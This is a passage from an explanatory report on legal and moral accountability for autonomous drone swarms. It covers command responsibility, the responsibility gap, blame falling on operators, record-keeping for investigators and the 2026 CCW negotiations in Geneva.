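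- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution;
- the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

The rule requires a crime, so it is hard to apply to a commander who ignored warnings about a recogniser, even though "should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. War crimes require a state of mind, and software has none, so a drone that destroys a tractor commits no crime for which the commander could answer. The duty to refer a matter for prosecution makes little sense either, since nobody can prosecute a drone.

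The Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, so legislators would have to change the law before a swarm could count as a commander's subordinate. The argument for that change is that the commander controls a swarm more completely than she controls any soldier, and it seems odd that replacing soldiers with software should lower her exposure to punishment. A narrower reform would create an offence of recklessly releasing an autonomous weapon, so that courts would judge the commander by her own decision.

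Article 28 still applies to the people under her command. If an operator recognises that a target is a tractor and approves the strike anyway, he commits a crime. A commander who had reports of such approvals and did nothing could be liable for it. An operator who approves a strike too quickly is careless, but carelessness is usually not enough to make it a crime.

The International Criminal Court may lack jurisdiction over a case. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members, although the court can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. Ukraine joined in 2025 but invoked a clause intended to exclude war crimes by its own nationals from the court's jurisdiction for seven years.

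### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of statutes. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", and in 2007 Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons. Combined, their case runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.
2. People can answer for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
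3. The developers of a learning machine can't do so, because it draws its own rules from data.
4. The commander can't do so either, because the machine chooses the targets.
5. The machine can't answer for anything, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. So nobody answers for the deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control everything they do but too young to be fully blamed for it.

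The second premise requires more foresight than we usually demand before blaming someone. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict which child he will hit, but we blame him for taking the risk. Similarly, the road-order commander can't predict which tractor the software will misclassify, but she can know that it will misclassify about eight civilian vehicles in 400. If she releases the swarm without approvals, she answers for that choice. This reply is weaker when the enemy uses a trick that no tester foresaw to raise the error rate to 10 percent.

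Whether the third premise holds depends on the software's design. Ukraine's developers retrain their recognisers between missions, and a force can freeze the software before each flight, as the road order would require. Testers can then measure its behaviour even if nobody can explain every decision. Software that kept learning while it flew over the road would be much closer to what Matthias described.

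Other critics dispute the first premise, since ordinary wars also involve deaths for which no one deserves blame. A shell with a hidden flaw can land on a house even when everyone involved has taken proper care. Sparrow could answer that armies try to make such accidents uncommon, whereas an army that buys 10,000 autonomous drones has chosen a system that causes them regularly.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest closing the gap by having a senior person agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. That would give the dead family's relatives someone to hold responsible and give the officer a reason to be careful. But it might also make the officer a scapegoat, since someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it.

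The argument overstates the problem in the tractor case, where several people probably made poor decisions about the training pictures, the tests or the number of operators. But each fault may be small compared with the harm, so punishing any one person for all five deaths would be unfair, and punishing everyone lightly would look like impunity. The argument is strongest for failures that arise between drones, because these can happen without anyone being careless. In a simulated crash that Yao's team found, for example, one drone's false position brought down another. The state can pay compensation in such cases without anyone being found guilty, but this does not satisfy Sparrow, who wants an individual to answer.

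### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different injustice, in which the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control over a technology takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

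One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but they had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation and had to take control when flying was hardest.

The operator who approved the tractor strike is in a similar position. If the log records only his click, he looks like the cause, because the log wouldn't show that 46 flags arrived in ten minutes, that the brigade had assigned him no help, or that his screen displayed "armour, 97 percent" over a blurred picture. Longo finds the same tendency in disaster response and recommends assigning accountability to roles explicitly. For the road, the commander would answer for the number of operators and the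 limits she set, the approving officials for accepting the test evidence, and the company for disclosing known faults. The operator would answer for the judgement he made with the time and pictures he had.

The system's design should not excuse every operator. An operator who has a clear picture, little else to deal with and 45 seconds to look has real control, and he cannot use the design as a defence if he approves a strike on an obvious tractor.

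### What investigators need

An investigator can sort out these responsibilities only if the records survive. In the Vincennes case, crewmen reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data later proved it had been climbing. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so a record of the radar data alone would have made the error look simpler than it was.

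| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The order as the commander gave it | What she wanted attacked, and until when |
| The order as software translated it | Whether 12:00 became 14:00, or a boundary moved |
| The software version on each drone | Whether testers had tried that version, and what the last update changed |
| Sensor data from before and during the strike | Whether the people on the trailer were visible, and from which drone |
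| The operator's screen, queue and approvals | What he could see, and whether he had 45 seconds or 13 |
| The limits in force, with every change | Whether the permission was still valid, and who had raised a cap |

The records should also cover vehicles that the swarm did not attack. Without them, investigators can't calculate an error rate or find out whether the software passed over nine similar tractors before it flagged the tenth. Ten seconds of video from two drones, at five megabits a second each, takes up 12.5 megabytes, so clips of all 440 vehicles would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Continuous video from 80 drones would come to about a terabyte, and sending it live would take 400 megabits a second, far too much for a jammed network. Reusable drones can store their video for download after landing, so only the attack drones need to transmit their short clips.

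The Senate committee's framework would require records of each choice of target, but somebody has to decide who keeps them. The best holder is an investigative office outside the brigade's chain of command. The brigade needs a working copy to correct faults the same day, but it shouldn't hold the only one, because its officers may be under investigation. Neither should the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in what the records show. During the mission, the system could send the investigative office a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Such a code gets through a poor link more easily than video.

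An office inside the armed forces may still protect them, so courts and a legislative committee with security clearance should be able to obtain the files. Whoever holds the files should keep them for decades, since the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes.

Getting access to the software may be the hardest part of an investigation. On the last day of the Geneva talks described below, Türkiye declared that nothing in the agreed report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. A country that buys its swarm abroad should therefore write investigators' access into the contract. Otherwise it may be able to prove that the recognition software mistook a trailer for an armoured vehicle, but not learn why.

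### The September text in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members can add protocols that restrict particular weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

In 2023, states told a group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

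The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. The description would therefore cover a road-order swarm whose software could attack without approval, even if a person approved every strike.

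Weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets" appear to fall outside the description. The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined that group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. As under the American directive, a general class such as "enemy armour" doesn't qualify, which makes it harder to claim that the commander chose each tank when she gave her order at dawn.

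The wording on human control changed during the talks. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the UN's automatic transcripts of the September meetings, the chair and Türkiye use the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer modifies "control". American delegates had refused the term "human control" in March, which may explain the new order.

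Türkiye also recorded its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. In its view, the report allows autonomous functions within mission limits that a person authorised earlier. A swarm released at dawn could fit that description, which brings back the reading that treats a whole mission as one attack.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Dropping the reference to traceability matters for the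 tractor case, because traceability would let an investigator follow a strike back to a decision.

The group had also removed a passage telling states not to make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he took the passage out and left it for possible future negotiations. Predictability may have partly survived, since he later told delegates that the report's safeguards depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

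### What states want, and what they agreed in November

The United States argues that existing law requires human judgement where it matters. According to the Lieber Institute's account, it also argues that a fixed standard of control would hamper forces against enemies who ignore it, and that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. In March the American delegation proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care". The phrase fits very different weapons, but good faith describes the operator's attitude, and an overloaded operator can approve 46 strikes in good faith.

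Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions. The Russian delegate says in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. He adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China was vaguer and supported further work on any mandate that everyone could accept.

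By September, 76 states wanted to begin formal negotiations on a treaty. Seventy of them were members of the convention, which is a majority but far from consensus. Austria's delegate argued that more discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open, and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more restrictions than the September text contains. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the July draft, proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can change use during a conflict, so a bus that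 carried soldiers in the morning can be carrying families by the afternoon.

Both additions would still allow the road-order swarm, because its targets are armoured vehicles. They would do little to protect the family on the trailer, whom the software mistook for a permitted target. But in 2021 the Red Cross recommended confining autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, which would rule out unsupervised attacks on this road.

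The convention's members held their review conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

The delegations reached a compromise after five days. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether to make it a binding protocol, according to Anews. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The new mandate still goes a little further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument.

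Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate.

Those states could negotiate elsewhere if the two years end in another deadlock. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. Russia has called discussion in other forums "counterproductive". States could negotiate a separate treaty faster, and it would change what its members buy and how they fight, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties.
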